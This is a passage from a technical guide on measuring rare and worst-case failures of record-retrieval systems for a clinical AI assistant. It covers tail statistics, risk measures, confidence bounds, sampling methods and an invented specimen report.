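The value of ε determines how much a total miss lowers a geometric mean. Halving any one score lowers the mean by the same factor, so a drop from rank 1 to rank 2 has the same effect as a drop from rank 2 to rank 4. Missing a note that would otherwise have ranked first has the same effect as 6.6 halvings if ε is 0.01, and 16.6 if it is 0.00001. Under MRR, the same miss lowers the mean only as much as two drops from rank 1 to rank 2.

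If two systems have the same number of total misses, the choice of ε cannot change which one has the higher geometric mean, provided that ε is below all their other scores. If the numbers differ, the system with fewer total misses always scores higher when ε is small enough. A tester should therefore choose ε before seeing the results, and report both ε and the number of total misses with the geometric mean.

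### The lowest scores

The other common approach is to look at the lowest scores first, or only at those. Let s<sub>(1)</sub> be a system's lowest score, s<sub>(2)</sub> its second lowest, and so on.

The minimum is s<sub>(1)</sub>. It is 0 for System A and 1/3 for System B.

Leximin compares s<sub>(1)</sub> first and uses s<sub>(2)</sub>, s<sub>(3)</sub> and later values only to break ties, so System B wins at the first comparison.

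The worst-fraction mean averages the lowest scores in a chosen fraction β of the queries:

worst-fraction mean = (s<sub>(1)</sub> + s<sub>(2)</sub> + … + s<sub>(m)</sub>) ÷ m, where m = βn

With ten queries and β = 20%, m is 2. System A's two lowest scores are both 0, so its worst-20% mean is 0, while System B's is 0.33. A larger fraction includes more routine queries and eventually reverses the result:

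| Worst fraction (β) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 100% (MRR) | 0.80 | 0.67 |

System B is ahead when β is below a third. The ranking of two systems can reverse at any fraction, so publishing the whole table, or a graph of it, is better than publishing one row. Readers can then see whether the winner depends on the tester's choice of fraction.

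#### The same idea in finance

Investors call this statistic conditional value at risk (CVaR) and calculate it from losses instead of scores. For a search with scores from 0 to 1, the loss can be 1 minus the score. A formula that also works when some cases are more likely than others is

CVaR = the lowest value, over all thresholds t, of t + (1/β) × Σ p<sub>i</sub> × max(0, loss<sub>i</sub> − t)

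where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of case i. The best threshold separates the worst fraction β from the rest, and the sum adds the average amount by which the worst cases exceed it. For System B with β = 20%, the losses on reciprocal rank are 2/3 for two queries, 1/2 for four and 0 for four. The best threshold is between 1/2 and 2/3. At t = 1/2 the formula gives 1/2 + 5 × 0.2 × 1/6, or 2/3, which is 1 minus the worst-20% mean of 1/3.

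CVaR reflects how bad the worst cases are, whereas a percentile only marks where they begin. Diaz mentions that researchers often report search speed as a percentile, such as the processing time that 95% of queries don't exceed. If the 95th percentile is two seconds, the slowest 5% could take three seconds or three minutes. Similarly, a low percentile of retrieval scores doesn't show how far the worst scores fall below it.

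#### Comparing real systems

The minimum rarely separates real systems. In the 2021 TREC evaluation, 83% of systems tied on their worst query. Diaz also examined three sets of recommendation data with 21 systems each, and within each set all the systems tied. The minimum also depends on the size of the test, because adding queries can lower it but never raise it. A system will therefore tend to look worse when tested on 1,000 queries than on 50.

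Leximin breaks most of these ties, and it can rank systems very differently from mean score. Besides the system that fell from 6th to 36th, one fell from 12th to 32nd, another fell from 16th to 44th, and a third rose from 25th to 11th.

Diaz also measured how closely leximin agrees with other statistics on the 110 sets of results from the 2004 robust track. These figures use average precision as the score for each query:

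| Statistic | Agreement with leximin (Kendall's τ) | Systems tied |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.88 | 54 |
| Area under the worst quarter | 0.68 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 2 |
| Queries with something relevant in the top ten | 0.57 | 95 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.47 | 2 |

A τ of 0.47 means that leximin and the ordinary mean order about three in four pairs of systems the same way. The statistics designed to measure poor performance agree with leximin more closely, though still far from perfectly, so a report that gives "worst-case performance" without naming the statistic leaves out important information.

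When Diaz scored each query by precision in the top ten, all 110 systems had a minimum of 0, and the agreement between leximin and the count of successful queries rose to 0.99. Leximin ranks systems with fewer zeros higher and uses the other scores only to break ties. For an assistant that reads ten records, a leximin ranking is therefore nearly the same as a ranking by total misses, and a table of misses is much easier to explain to a clinician.

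Diaz also tests each statistic against the Pareto property, which requires a system to rank higher if it does better on one query and no worse on any other. The ordinary mean and leximin satisfy it, and so does the geometric mean if all scores are above ε. The minimum, the area under the worst quarter and the worst-fraction mean do not. If System B moved the emergency contact from rank 2 to rank 1, its worst-20% mean would still be 0.33. Missing this improvement is harmless if the tester also reports the ordinary mean, which would rise.

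All these statistics are calculated from each system's own worst queries, which may differ between systems, and failing to retrieve a pharmacy lowers them as much as failing to retrieve an allergy. Testers should therefore list the queries behind the statistic or calculate it for each slice.

### Several meanings of one query

A search can also serve some users badly because people mean different things by the same words. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (Takehi, Diaz and Sakai, 2025) gives the example of a search for "jaguar" that returns only results about the car when some users want the animal. The paper's measure, VRisk, applies CVaR to the possible meanings of one query.

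Search engines have long tried to cover several meanings, and researchers usually score the attempt by averaging over the meanings, weighted by how many users have each one in mind. Takehi and colleagues prove that for simple measures this average gives no protection to a minority. If the score is the average relevance of the k results, then

Σ<sub>c</sub> P(c) × (1/k) Σ<sub>d</sub> rel(d, c) = (1/k) Σ<sub>d</sub> [Σ<sub>c</sub> P(c) × rel(d, c)]

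where P(c) is the share of users who have meaning c in mind and rel(d, c) is the relevance of document d to them. The left side scores the list for each meaning and then averages. The right side gives each document its average relevance over all users, as an ordinary search engine would. The two sides are equal because the order of adding makes no difference, so the best list for one is the best list for the other.

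Suppose 51% of users mean the car and 49% the animal, and the search returns two documents, each fully relevant to one meaning and irrelevant to the other. Two documents about the car have an average relevance of 0.51, while one about each meaning has an average of 0.50. The first list scores higher even though it gives 49% of users nothing relevant. It also scores higher on NDCG averaged over the two meanings, by 0.51 to 0.50.

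VRisk first works out the loss for each meaning, which is the difference between the score of the best possible list for that meaning and the score of the actual list. It then takes the average loss over the worst-served fraction β of users:

| List | Loss for the car | Loss for the animal | VRisk, β = 49% | VRisk, β = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two about the car | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| One about each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

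A lower VRisk is better, so the mixed list scores clearly better when β is 49%. When β is 100%, VRisk is the average loss over all users, and the one-sided list again scores slightly better.

The researchers chose a fraction, β, instead of the single worst meaning because a meaning that only 0.0001% of users have in mind could otherwise determine the whole list. A medical search may need to give rare meanings more weight. If 2% of clinicians who type "penicillin" want to know about an allergy and the rest want past prescriptions, a β of 20% would mix the allergy searches with many harmless ones. The clinic would need a β of 2% or less, or an extra penalty for missing the allergy.

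Takehi and colleagues also built VRisker, which constructs a list by repeatedly adding the document that lowers VRisk most. For simple measures, they prove that it achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible reduction. In tests on two collections of ambiguous web queries and one of film ratings, it reduced worst-case failures by up to 33% while lowering average performance by as little as 2%. Many existing methods for covering several meanings of a query were barely safer than an ordinary ranking.

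Those two percentages are the most favourable results, not typical ones. The method also requires the developer to know in advance the possible meanings of a query, how common each one is and which documents suit it. Public test collections supply this information, but a clinic would have to gather it from its own staff's searches.

### Replacing one retriever with another

A clinic changing its search system may care less about the new system's lowest scores than about which queries would get worse results. Staff know the old system's weaknesses and may have learned to work around them, but they won't expect new ones. Baseline-relative risk measures compare the two systems on each query and give extra weight to those on which the new one does worse.

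The simplest is URisk. Diaz, who calls it risk-penalized gain, traces it to methods from financial risk modelling. TREC's web track also ran a task that scored systems on how much they lost relative to a baseline. In Diaz's notation,

URisk = (total of the gains − (1 + α) × total of the losses) ÷ n

where the gains and losses are the differences in score on the queries where the new system does better or worse, and α is the extra penalty for a loss. Despite its name, a higher URisk is better. With α = 0 it is simply the difference between the two means.

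If the clinic replaces System A with System B, it gains 0.67 points of reciprocal rank and loses 2, so with no extra penalty URisk is (0.67 − 2)/10, or −0.13. On hit rate@5 the allergy and blood-thinner queries gain 1 each and nothing gets worse, so URisk is 2/10, or +0.20. The table adds the opposite change and two larger penalties:

| Change | Score | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
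| A to B | Reciprocal rank | −0.13 | −0.33 | −1.13 |
| B to A | Reciprocal rank | +0.13 | +0.07 | −0.20 |
| A to B | Hit rate@5 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| B to A | Hit rate@5 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −1.20 |

A risk measure has the same limitations as the score it is calculated from. With reciprocal rank, increasing the penalty makes the move to System B look worse, even though only System B finds the allergy note. The extra penalty applies to the four notes that slipped from first to second, which a language model reading five notes would still receive.

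With α = 5, reciprocal rank also counts against a change in either direction, so a clinic would keep whichever system it already had. The measure is meant to be somewhat cautious about change, but this becomes a fault when the old system is dangerous. Diaz shows that α contributes only this caution. If a tester calculates URisk in both directions and subtracts one from the other, the result is always (2 + α) times the difference in means, so α does not affect which system wins.

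#### TRisk and GeoRisk

URisk doesn't indicate whether a difference could be due to chance. TRisk divides it by its standard error, an estimate of how much URisk would vary from one sample of queries to another:

TRisk = URisk ÷ standard error of URisk

TRisk values below about −2 suggest a real risk, and values above about +2 suggest a real improvement. Moving from System A to System B with no extra penalty gives a TRisk of −1.2 on reciprocal rank and +1.5 on hit rate@5. Neither result is conclusive, as expected with ten queries.

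GeoRisk compares a system with a group of systems instead of a single baseline. It first works out the score that a system would be expected to get on each query:

expected score = system's total score × query's total score ÷ total of all scores

Here the query's total is its score summed over all the systems. If the group contains only Systems A and B, System A's expected reciprocal rank on the allergy query is 8 × 0.33 ÷ 14.67, or 0.18. Its actual score is 0. GeoRisk divides each difference between actual and expected scores by the square root of the expected score, and adds up the results with shortfalls multiplied by 1 + α. It then combines the sum, Z, with the system's mean score:

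GeoRisk = √(mean score × Φ(Z/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A system needs both a good average and few large shortfalls to score well. On the clinic's reciprocal ranks, System A leads by 0.62 to 0.59 with no extra penalty, and System B leads by 0.48 to 0.46 with α = 5.

GeoRisk thus partly corrects for the weakness of reciprocal rank in this example, because when the group as a whole scores poorly on a query, the expected score is low and GeoRisk divides by a small number. But the correction depends on which systems are in the group. Adding a third retriever would change the expected scores, and could reverse the ranking of the first two even if their results stayed the same.

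#### Choosing the score first

Takehi and colleagues allow VRisk to use an existing system as its target instead of the best possible list. The same idea works across queries. The tester calculates how much each query loses in the change, counts gains as 0, and averages the worst 20% of losses:

| Change | Worst-20% loss on reciprocal rank | Worst-20% loss on hit rate@5 |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.50 | 0 |
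| B to A | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Moving to System B looks riskier than moving to System A when measured by reciprocal rank, but hit rate@5 shows that only the move to System A loses any notes from the top five results.

For an assistant that passes five notes to its language model, the clinic should therefore calculate the risk from hit rate@5, multiplying each loss by the penalty its clinicians have set for that kind of query.

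## How should rare failures be sampled, bounded and reported?

System B found the right note for all ten of the clinic's queries, but ten queries are too few to show that it rarely fails. Even if it missed a quarter of all notes, it would have about a 6% chance of finding ten in a row. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 26%, because at that rate it would have a 5% chance of ten successes in a row.

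System A missed two notes, so the standard exact method, Clopper–Pearson, gives a two-sided 95% interval of about 3% to 56% for its miss rate. If the true miss rate were at the lower end, the same test would produce two or more misses only 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, it would produce two or fewer equally rarely.

The test is also weak evidence that System B misses fewer notes than System A. With five notes passed to the model, their results differ on only two queries. If each difference were equally likely to favour either system, both differences would favour System B a quarter of the time. A conventionally significant result requires at least six differences, all favouring the same system.

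### The rule of three

If a system misses a share p of queries, its chance of no misses in n independent queries is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. They advised using it for more than 30 patients. With ten queries, it gives an upper bound of 30% instead of the exact 26%.

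A bound of 1% needs 299 queries without a miss, and a bound of 0.1% needs 2,995. A tester can also allow a few misses by planning a larger test. The last column shows why this may be worthwhile:

| Misses allowed | Queries needed for a 1% bound | Chance that a system with a true miss rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

The shortest test would reject a system that is twice as good as required almost four times out of five.

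Showing that a new system has halved the miss rate is harder still. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a run of queries without a failure favours one failure rate over another. It takes 458 such queries to favour 0.5% over 1% by a factor of ten. With rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, 520 such queries favour the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3.

To calculate the chance that the miss rate is below 1%, the tester needs a prior, a statement of which rates were plausible before the test. A 95% bound of 1% doesn't mean that this chance is 95%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, although the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. With a prior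 based on the old agent's record, the 95% limit falls to 0.11%.

That result depends heavily on the prior. Even the priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance give different limits when a test finds no failures. For ten observations, the number in the clinic's test, Winkler and colleagues found that such priors gave 95% limits ranging from almost 0 to 23.8%. A clinic could reasonably base a prior on earlier versions of the same search, but it should also publish the rule-of-three bound so that readers can see what the new test supports by itself.

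A clinic should use the upper bound on the miss rate to decide whether a search is safe enough, but use the average of the plausible rates when multiplying misses by their penalties to get the expected harm. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound on the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using the average of the plausible rates put it at 5.3%, so the more cautious estimate of the test's errors made the diagnosis look less likely.

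### When the bound fails

The rule of three assumes that the test queries are independent and come from the same source as the queries staff will ask. The clinic's ten queries do not meet the second condition because its testers chose them. The 26% bound therefore applies only to hypothetical queries like the ones they chose.

Independence often fails when testers make many queries from a few facts. Suppose they write ten versions of each of 30 questions. If all ten versions succeed or fail together, the 300 queries contain only 30 independent results, and a test without misses gives a bound of 9.5% instead of 1%. For partly related results, a common approximation is

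effective number of queries = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of queries in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, 300 queries are worth about 81, and the bound is roughly 3.6%.

Fuhr gives an example in which a tester looks at the top ten results for 50 queries and finds that 70% are relevant. Treating these as 500 independent results gives a 95% interval of 65.8% to 73.9%, which is too narrow because only the 50 queries are independent.

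Deciding when to stop based on the results can also invalidate the bound. If a tester starts again after every miss, even a system with a 1% miss rate will eventually get through 299 queries without one. The tester should fix the number of queries in advance, or use a method designed for repeated checking, which gives a wider interval.

*Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that three 95% intervals do not give 95% confidence that all three are right. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error allowance among the intervals. A clinic that wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% in all five dangerous slices then needs 459 queries without a miss in each slice, instead of 299.

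A test set also becomes less useful as developers tune the system on it. If a developer finds three missed allergies, fixes the search and runs the same queries again, a perfect score shows only that the fix worked on those queries. The clinic needs new queries to bound the miss rate of the repaired search.

### Why tail means are noisy

The worst-10% mean is less certain than the overall mean because it depends on a tenth of the queries. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, rewrite the CVaR formula in terms of scores, which shows how much less certain it is:

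worst-fraction mean = q − (average shortfall below q) ÷ β

where β is the fraction and q is the score at its upper edge. The shortfall is how far a score falls below q, or 0 if it doesn't. In their example, 4% of scores are 0, 8% are 0.5 and 88% are 1. With β = 10%, q is 0.5 and the average shortfall is 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.02, so the worst-10% mean is 0.5 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.3. Dividing by β multiplies any error in the shortfall by ten.

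If these were the scores on 300 queries, the overall mean would be 0.92, give or take about 0.03, and the worst-10% mean would be 0.30, give or take about 0.11. The tester would need about 18 times as many queries to measure the worst-10% mean as precisely as the overall mean.

A worst-fraction mean can also be redundant. Bourigault and colleagues show that when imperfect results are rarer than the chosen fraction, the worst-fraction mean depends only on the overall mean. For example, if a search misses 2% of notes and scores 1 on the rest, its worst-10% mean is 0.8, which readers could have calculated from the miss rate. In such cases, the number of misses is clearer.

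#### Bootstrap intervals

A tester can use the bootstrap to get an interval for a statistic that has no simple interval formula, such as the mean reciprocal rank of the worst 10% of queries. A program draws n queries at random from the n test queries, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several queries concern the same patient, the program should draw patients instead of single queries, and include all of each patient's queries.

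The bootstrap cannot produce a failure that the test didn't contain. For System B, no draw contains a miss, so the interval for its miss rate is 0% to 0%. *Scoring What Matters* warns about this problem. For System A, the bootstrap interval is 0% to 50%, which includes 0% even though the system has already missed two notes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that both bootstrap intervals and the usual intervals based on a normal distribution perform poorly in small evaluations. It recommends alternatives for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Testers should use the exact method for counts of misses, and be wary of a bootstrap interval for a tail mean if only a few queries fall in the tail.

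When two systems answer the same queries, the program should draw each query together with both systems' results. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) compares two versions of Archivist, the author's own memory product, on LongMemEval's 500 questions. The full version answered 474 correctly and a simpler one 454. The paired 95% interval for the difference was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gain. But Chanhnourack developed the system on the same 500 questions, so the interval doesn't show how it would do on other questions.

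### Sampling where failures are likely

Ordinary random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth that size would take about ten million runs. They reduced the number of runs needed by sampling more heavily where language models tended to fail.

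Their test used school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues used a first round of runs to find such values, sampled them more often, and corrected for the extra sampling:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ failure<sub>i</sub> × P<sub>i</sub>/Q<sub>i</sub>

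Here failure<sub>i</sub> is 1 if run i failed and 0 if not, P<sub>i</sub> is the ordinary probability of choosing that input and Q<sub>i</sub> is its probability in the new sample. An input sampled ten times as often as usual therefore counts a tenth as much. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs to reach the same precision. It also distinguished two models that both scored above 99.9%, one of which failed 0.025% of the time and the other 0.061%.

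A clinic can use the same correction with whole slices, such as all searches about allergies. If these make up 2% of searches, a random sample of 1,000 includes only about 20 of them. A system that misses the right note in 5% of allergy searches has a 36% chance of finding it in all 20. The clinic can instead test 300 allergy searches, then estimate the overall miss rate by multiplying each slice's miss rate by its share of real searches and adding the results.

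The tester may be wrong about where failures occur. If a failure turns up in a region that the new sample rarely covers, P/Q is very large and that one result can dominate the estimate. To limit this, Kim and colleagues mixed some ordinary random sampling into the new sample. If a fifth of the sample is ordinary, no result can count more than five times as much as usual. A program could check the answers to their problems, but a clinic has to pay someone to find the relevant note for every extra query.

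#### Tail-influence sampling

Testers can use Bourigault and colleagues' method, tail-influence sampling, to choose which steps of a process to test most. It suits an assistant that works in several steps with variable results, such as rewriting a question, searching and checking the answer, if the tester can run each step separately.

The tester first runs each step a few times and builds a simple model of its possible results. A program uses these models to calculate how much the uncertainty about each step affects the worst-fraction mean, then divides the remaining runs among the steps roughly in proportion to that effect.

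A short first round can miss the rare result that matters most, and the program would then undersample the step that produces it. A more cautious version averages each step's share with how often the assistant uses that step. On financial questions that a language model reviewed in six calls, the cautious version's estimates had a mean squared error 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than estimates from complete runs that used the same resources.

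Those experiments did not test retrieval from records. If a search always returns the same list for the same query, there is no variation to sample, and the clinic is mainly uncertain about which queries staff will enter. The method would help more with an agent that rewords its searches. The method also loses its advantage when failures are rarer than the chosen tail fraction.

### Reading the apparent failures

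Labelling errors matter more as real failures become rarer. If a search misses the right note on 0.5% of queries and faulty labels make another 0.5% look like misses, about half of the apparent misses are false. In a test of 300 queries with no real misses, three false ones would raise the upper bound on the miss rate from 1.0% to 2.6%. The clinic should therefore have someone read every apparent failure on a dangerous query.

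A reviewer checking the failures needs to see the query, the note marked as relevant and the list that the search returned, but should not know which system produced the list. The reviewer classifies each case as a real miss, a labelling error or doubtful, and should judge a random sample of successes in the same way. A report should give both the original and the corrected failure counts.

Zhao and colleagues used a language model to check the labels in their memory benchmark and had people check up to 100 marked query-record pairs in each dataset. Even if people find no errors in 100 pairs, the error rate could still be 3% by the rule of three. Checking marked pairs also can't reveal relevant records that nobody marked.

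Judgements of final answers vary too. When Chanhnourack had the same language model judge the same 500 answers again, three verdicts changed. A list of questionable entries in the answer key, drawn from one model's failures, contained one clear defect and seven borderline cases. Archivist scored 479 and 475 correct answers in two full runs, and the best published result that Chanhnourack considered comparable was 478. The ranking therefore depended on differences no larger than the judge's inconsistency.

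Someone who reads only failures can also approve a harmful repair, because they don't see the correct answers it spoils. Chanhnourack tried adding a step that checked the assistant's draft answers, but rejected it after it fixed three wrong answers and spoiled 11 of 58 correct ones.

After reading the failures, the tester can group them by cause and estimate how many causes are still unseen. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next query reveals a new cause is

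causes seen exactly once ÷ number of queries

If 1,000 queries reveal five causes of failure, three of them seen only once, the estimated chance that the next query reveals a new cause is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the tester checks it.

### Choosing how many records to return

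Conformal risk control uses queries with known relevant records to choose a setting, such as the cutoff k. A larger k can only reduce the number of total misses. The tester sets an acceptable miss rate, α, and picks the smallest k for which

(misses at k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next query as a miss in advance. On the clinic's ten queries, the left side is:

| k | System A | System B |
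|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/11 = 27% | 7/11 = 64% |
| 2 | 3/11 = 27% | 3/11 = 27% |
| 3 | 3/11 = 27% | 1/11 = 9% |
| 10 | 3/11 = 27% | 1/11 = 9% |

With α = 10%, the clinic would forward the top three notes from System B (k = 3). No k meets this limit for System A, because its ten-note lists omit two relevant notes. Ten queries are too few to support an α below 9%.

The guarantee is that the next query has at most a probability α of a miss, if it comes from the same source as the test queries. That probability is an average over all the sets of test queries the clinic might have drawn, some of which would lead it to choose too small a k. An α of 1% therefore needs only 99 queries without a miss, whereas the rule of three needs 299 to bound the miss rate of one fixed system with 95% confidence.

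A stricter method, Learn then Test, starts with the largest k and tests whether the data rule out a miss rate above α. It then tries smaller values in turn and stops at the first one that fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k that passes has a true miss rate of α or less, where δ is the chance of error the tester will accept.

#### Searches with two stages

In *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2025) choose separate settings to control how many documents are kept when collecting candidates and when reordering them. Each stage has its own limit on average loss. The first limit matters because the second stage can't recover a document that the first one dropped.

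The two-stage version of Learn then Test certifies pairs of settings, one for each stage. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every certified pair keeps both average losses within their limits, so the developer can choose whichever pair uses the fewest resources. The two-stage version of conformal risk control first picks a first-stage setting generous enough to make both limits attainable, then picks a second-stage setting. It keeps the expected first-stage loss within its limit for any workable number of test queries. For the second stage, the guarantee holds only as the number of queries grows very large, unless the tester splits the queries into two groups and accepts a further assumption.

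#### Deciding when to search or abstain

*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses similar statistics to set two thresholds for an assistant's uncertainty score. The assistant first answers without searching. If its score is above the first threshold, it searches and answers again. If the new score is above the second threshold, it declines to answer. The method doesn't choose how many records to return.

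For each pair of thresholds, the tester counts the answers the assistant would give, M, and the wrong ones among them, K. A binomial test gives the probability of K or fewer errors if the true error rate were α. With 200 answers, three errors and α = 5%, the probability is 0.9%, which is good evidence that the rate is lower. Because the tester tries many pairs, Jia and colleagues divide the error allowance δ among them and pass it on from each successful test to neighbouring pairs. Among the pairs that pass, they choose the one that lets the assistant answer the most questions.

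The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among the answers given is no more than α. In experiments with δ = 10%, the measured error rate exceeded α in fewer than 10% of random splits of the data. By default, though, an answer counted as correct if it was similar enough to the reference. The guarantee then limits only the rate of dissimilar answers, and an answer with a wrong dose might be similar enough to count as correct.

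#### Why one query may still fail

These guarantees don't ensure that any particular query will succeed. If allergy questions make up 2% of queries, a search system could miss every allergy note and still keep its overall miss rate within a 5% limit. The clinic can set a separate limit for allergy questions, but it then needs enough of them to choose k for that group. Even then, the limit applies to the average across allergy questions, so the system could still miss a patient's only allergy note if it uses an unusual abbreviation.

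The guarantees also depend on future queries resembling the test queries. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examined rules for accepting a model's decisions only when its confidence is high enough. The guarantee from Learn then Test held in all 190 cases of one comparison, but on a set of new items, a 99% guarantee failed in 30% of the draws. A clinic should repeat the calibration when its records or its staff's questions change.

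### Running the same query again

An assistant that rewords queries or varies its answers may succeed on one run and fail on the next. If a query fails on 10% of runs, one run misses the problem 90% of the time and ten runs miss it 35% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes spending extra runs on queries that have not failed yet but resemble those that have. Running 30 queries ten times each shows how much the results vary, but it does not replace testing new queries.

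Worst-at-k, used in OpenAI's HealthBench test of medical conversations, describes how bad the results can get over k runs. Here k is the number of runs, not the number of records as in recall@k. The tester collects several responses to a query, finds the lowest score in every possible set of k responses, and averages those lowest scores. If nine of ten responses score 1 and the other scores 0, worst-at-1 is 0.9, worst-at-5 is 0.5 and worst-at-10 is 0.

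*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied the measure to 60 clinical cases with ten responses each. The scores of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two thirds as the number of responses, k, rose from one to ten. The score of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, fell by about a third, and Claude 3.7 scored below 0.1 at k = 10. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

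With ten responses, worst-at-10 is the lowest score, so one faulty judgement can decide it for a case. A clinician who asks once is also unlikely to get that worst response. The average failure rate is a better guide to a single use, while worst-at-k shows what staff may encounter if they ask the same question many times.

### A specimen report

In the following invented report, the clinic has retested System B on 1,000 queries before using it to replace System A. All intervals are two-sided 95% intervals, calculated separately for each figure.

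| Item | Invented result for System B |
|---|---|
| Record | One note; each search covers one patient's notes |
| Cutoff | k = 5, the number of notes passed to the language model |
| Queries | 400 routine, 300 allergy and 300 blood-thinner queries, drawn at random within each group from staff searches, each about a different patient |
| Share of real searches | Routine 97%, allergy 2%, blood thinner 1% |
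| Recall@5, as the fraction of relevant notes found | 98.0%; equal to the hit rate and the complete-evidence rate, because each query has one relevant note |
| MRR@10 | 0.78 (0.75 to 0.81) |
| Total misses at k = 5 | 11 of 1,000 queries; 2.0% (0.7% to 3.4%) after weighting by real use |
| Worst-10% mean of reciprocal rank | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.23) |
| Runs | One per query; the search returns the same list each time |

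The weighted miss rate is higher than 11 in 1,000 because the test includes many more allergy and blood-thinner queries than staff ask, and System B does better on those than on routine ones. The clinic weighted the recall, MRR and worst-10% mean in the same way.

| Slice | Total misses | Interval for the miss rate | Notes that System A found and B missed | Notes that System B found and A missed |
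|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8 of 400 | 0.9% to 3.9% | 3 | 5 |
| Allergy | 1 of 300 | 0.01% to 1.8% | 0 | 41 |
| Blood thinner | 2 of 300 | 0.1% to 2.4% | 1 | 38 |

Two clinicians read the three critical failures:

| Query | What happened | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | The only allergy note uses the abbreviation "PCN" and ranked 14th | Real miss; System A missed it too |
| Blood-thinner dose, first patient | Seven older dosing notes ranked above the current one | Real miss; System A had found the current note |
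| Blood-thinner dose, second patient | The second result was an unmarked copy of the current dosing note | Labelling error |

Correcting the label leaves one real blood-thinner miss in 300, with an interval of 0.01% to 1.8%. The clinicians also read 100 successful queries and found no errors.

Suppose the clinic had set a limit in advance of a 1% miss rate in each dangerous slice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* calls a promise kept if the whole interval is within the limit, broken if the whole interval is above it, and undetermined otherwise. Both slices are undetermined. System B is clearly better than System A on dangerous queries, so the clinic has good reason to switch, but it can't yet claim to have met its limit. It should configure the search to treat "PCN" as penicillin and rank the latest dose first, then test the result on new queries.

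#### Two published benchmarks

Cherif's 2026 memory benchmark reports Recall@5 for five memory methods on each of three datasets, which contain 200, 187 and 104 questions, and gives each method's average MRR. The separate Recall@5 figures are valuable because an average can conceal a poor result on one dataset. Embedding search has an average Recall@5 of 0.792, but only 0.573 on LoCoMo, where the other four methods score 0.005 or less.

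Cherif describes the differences between methods as "exact, not sampling estimates", because the system gives the same output every time. That is true for these 491 questions, but other questions would give different scores. If recall on each LoCoMo question were either 0 or 1, the interval around 0.573 would be about 0.50 to 0.64. The real interval is probably wider, because the 200 questions come from only ten conversations. Embedding search's lead on LoCoMo is far too large for this uncertainty to matter, but its average lead in answer quality over a simple window of recent turns is 0.019, which is much less secure. Cherif's released files include bootstrap intervals, which should be reported with the scores.

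Zhao and colleagues state the record unit for each of their 22 datasets and break down the results by type of memory. Their software can calculate recall and MRR at any cutoff, but the main score is NDCG@10, averaged over datasets with equal weight, although one dataset has 36 queries and another has 121,475. If a system's score on one query in the 36-query dataset rises from 0 to 1, its overall score rises by about 0.13 points out of 100. The best two models are only 1.16 points apart.

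Maintainers of a public benchmark can publish each system's score on every query, so that others can calculate misses, tail means and paired intervals for the queries that matter to them. The maintainers can't do this for a particular clinic themselves, because they don't know which queries are dangerous there or which system the clinic used before.
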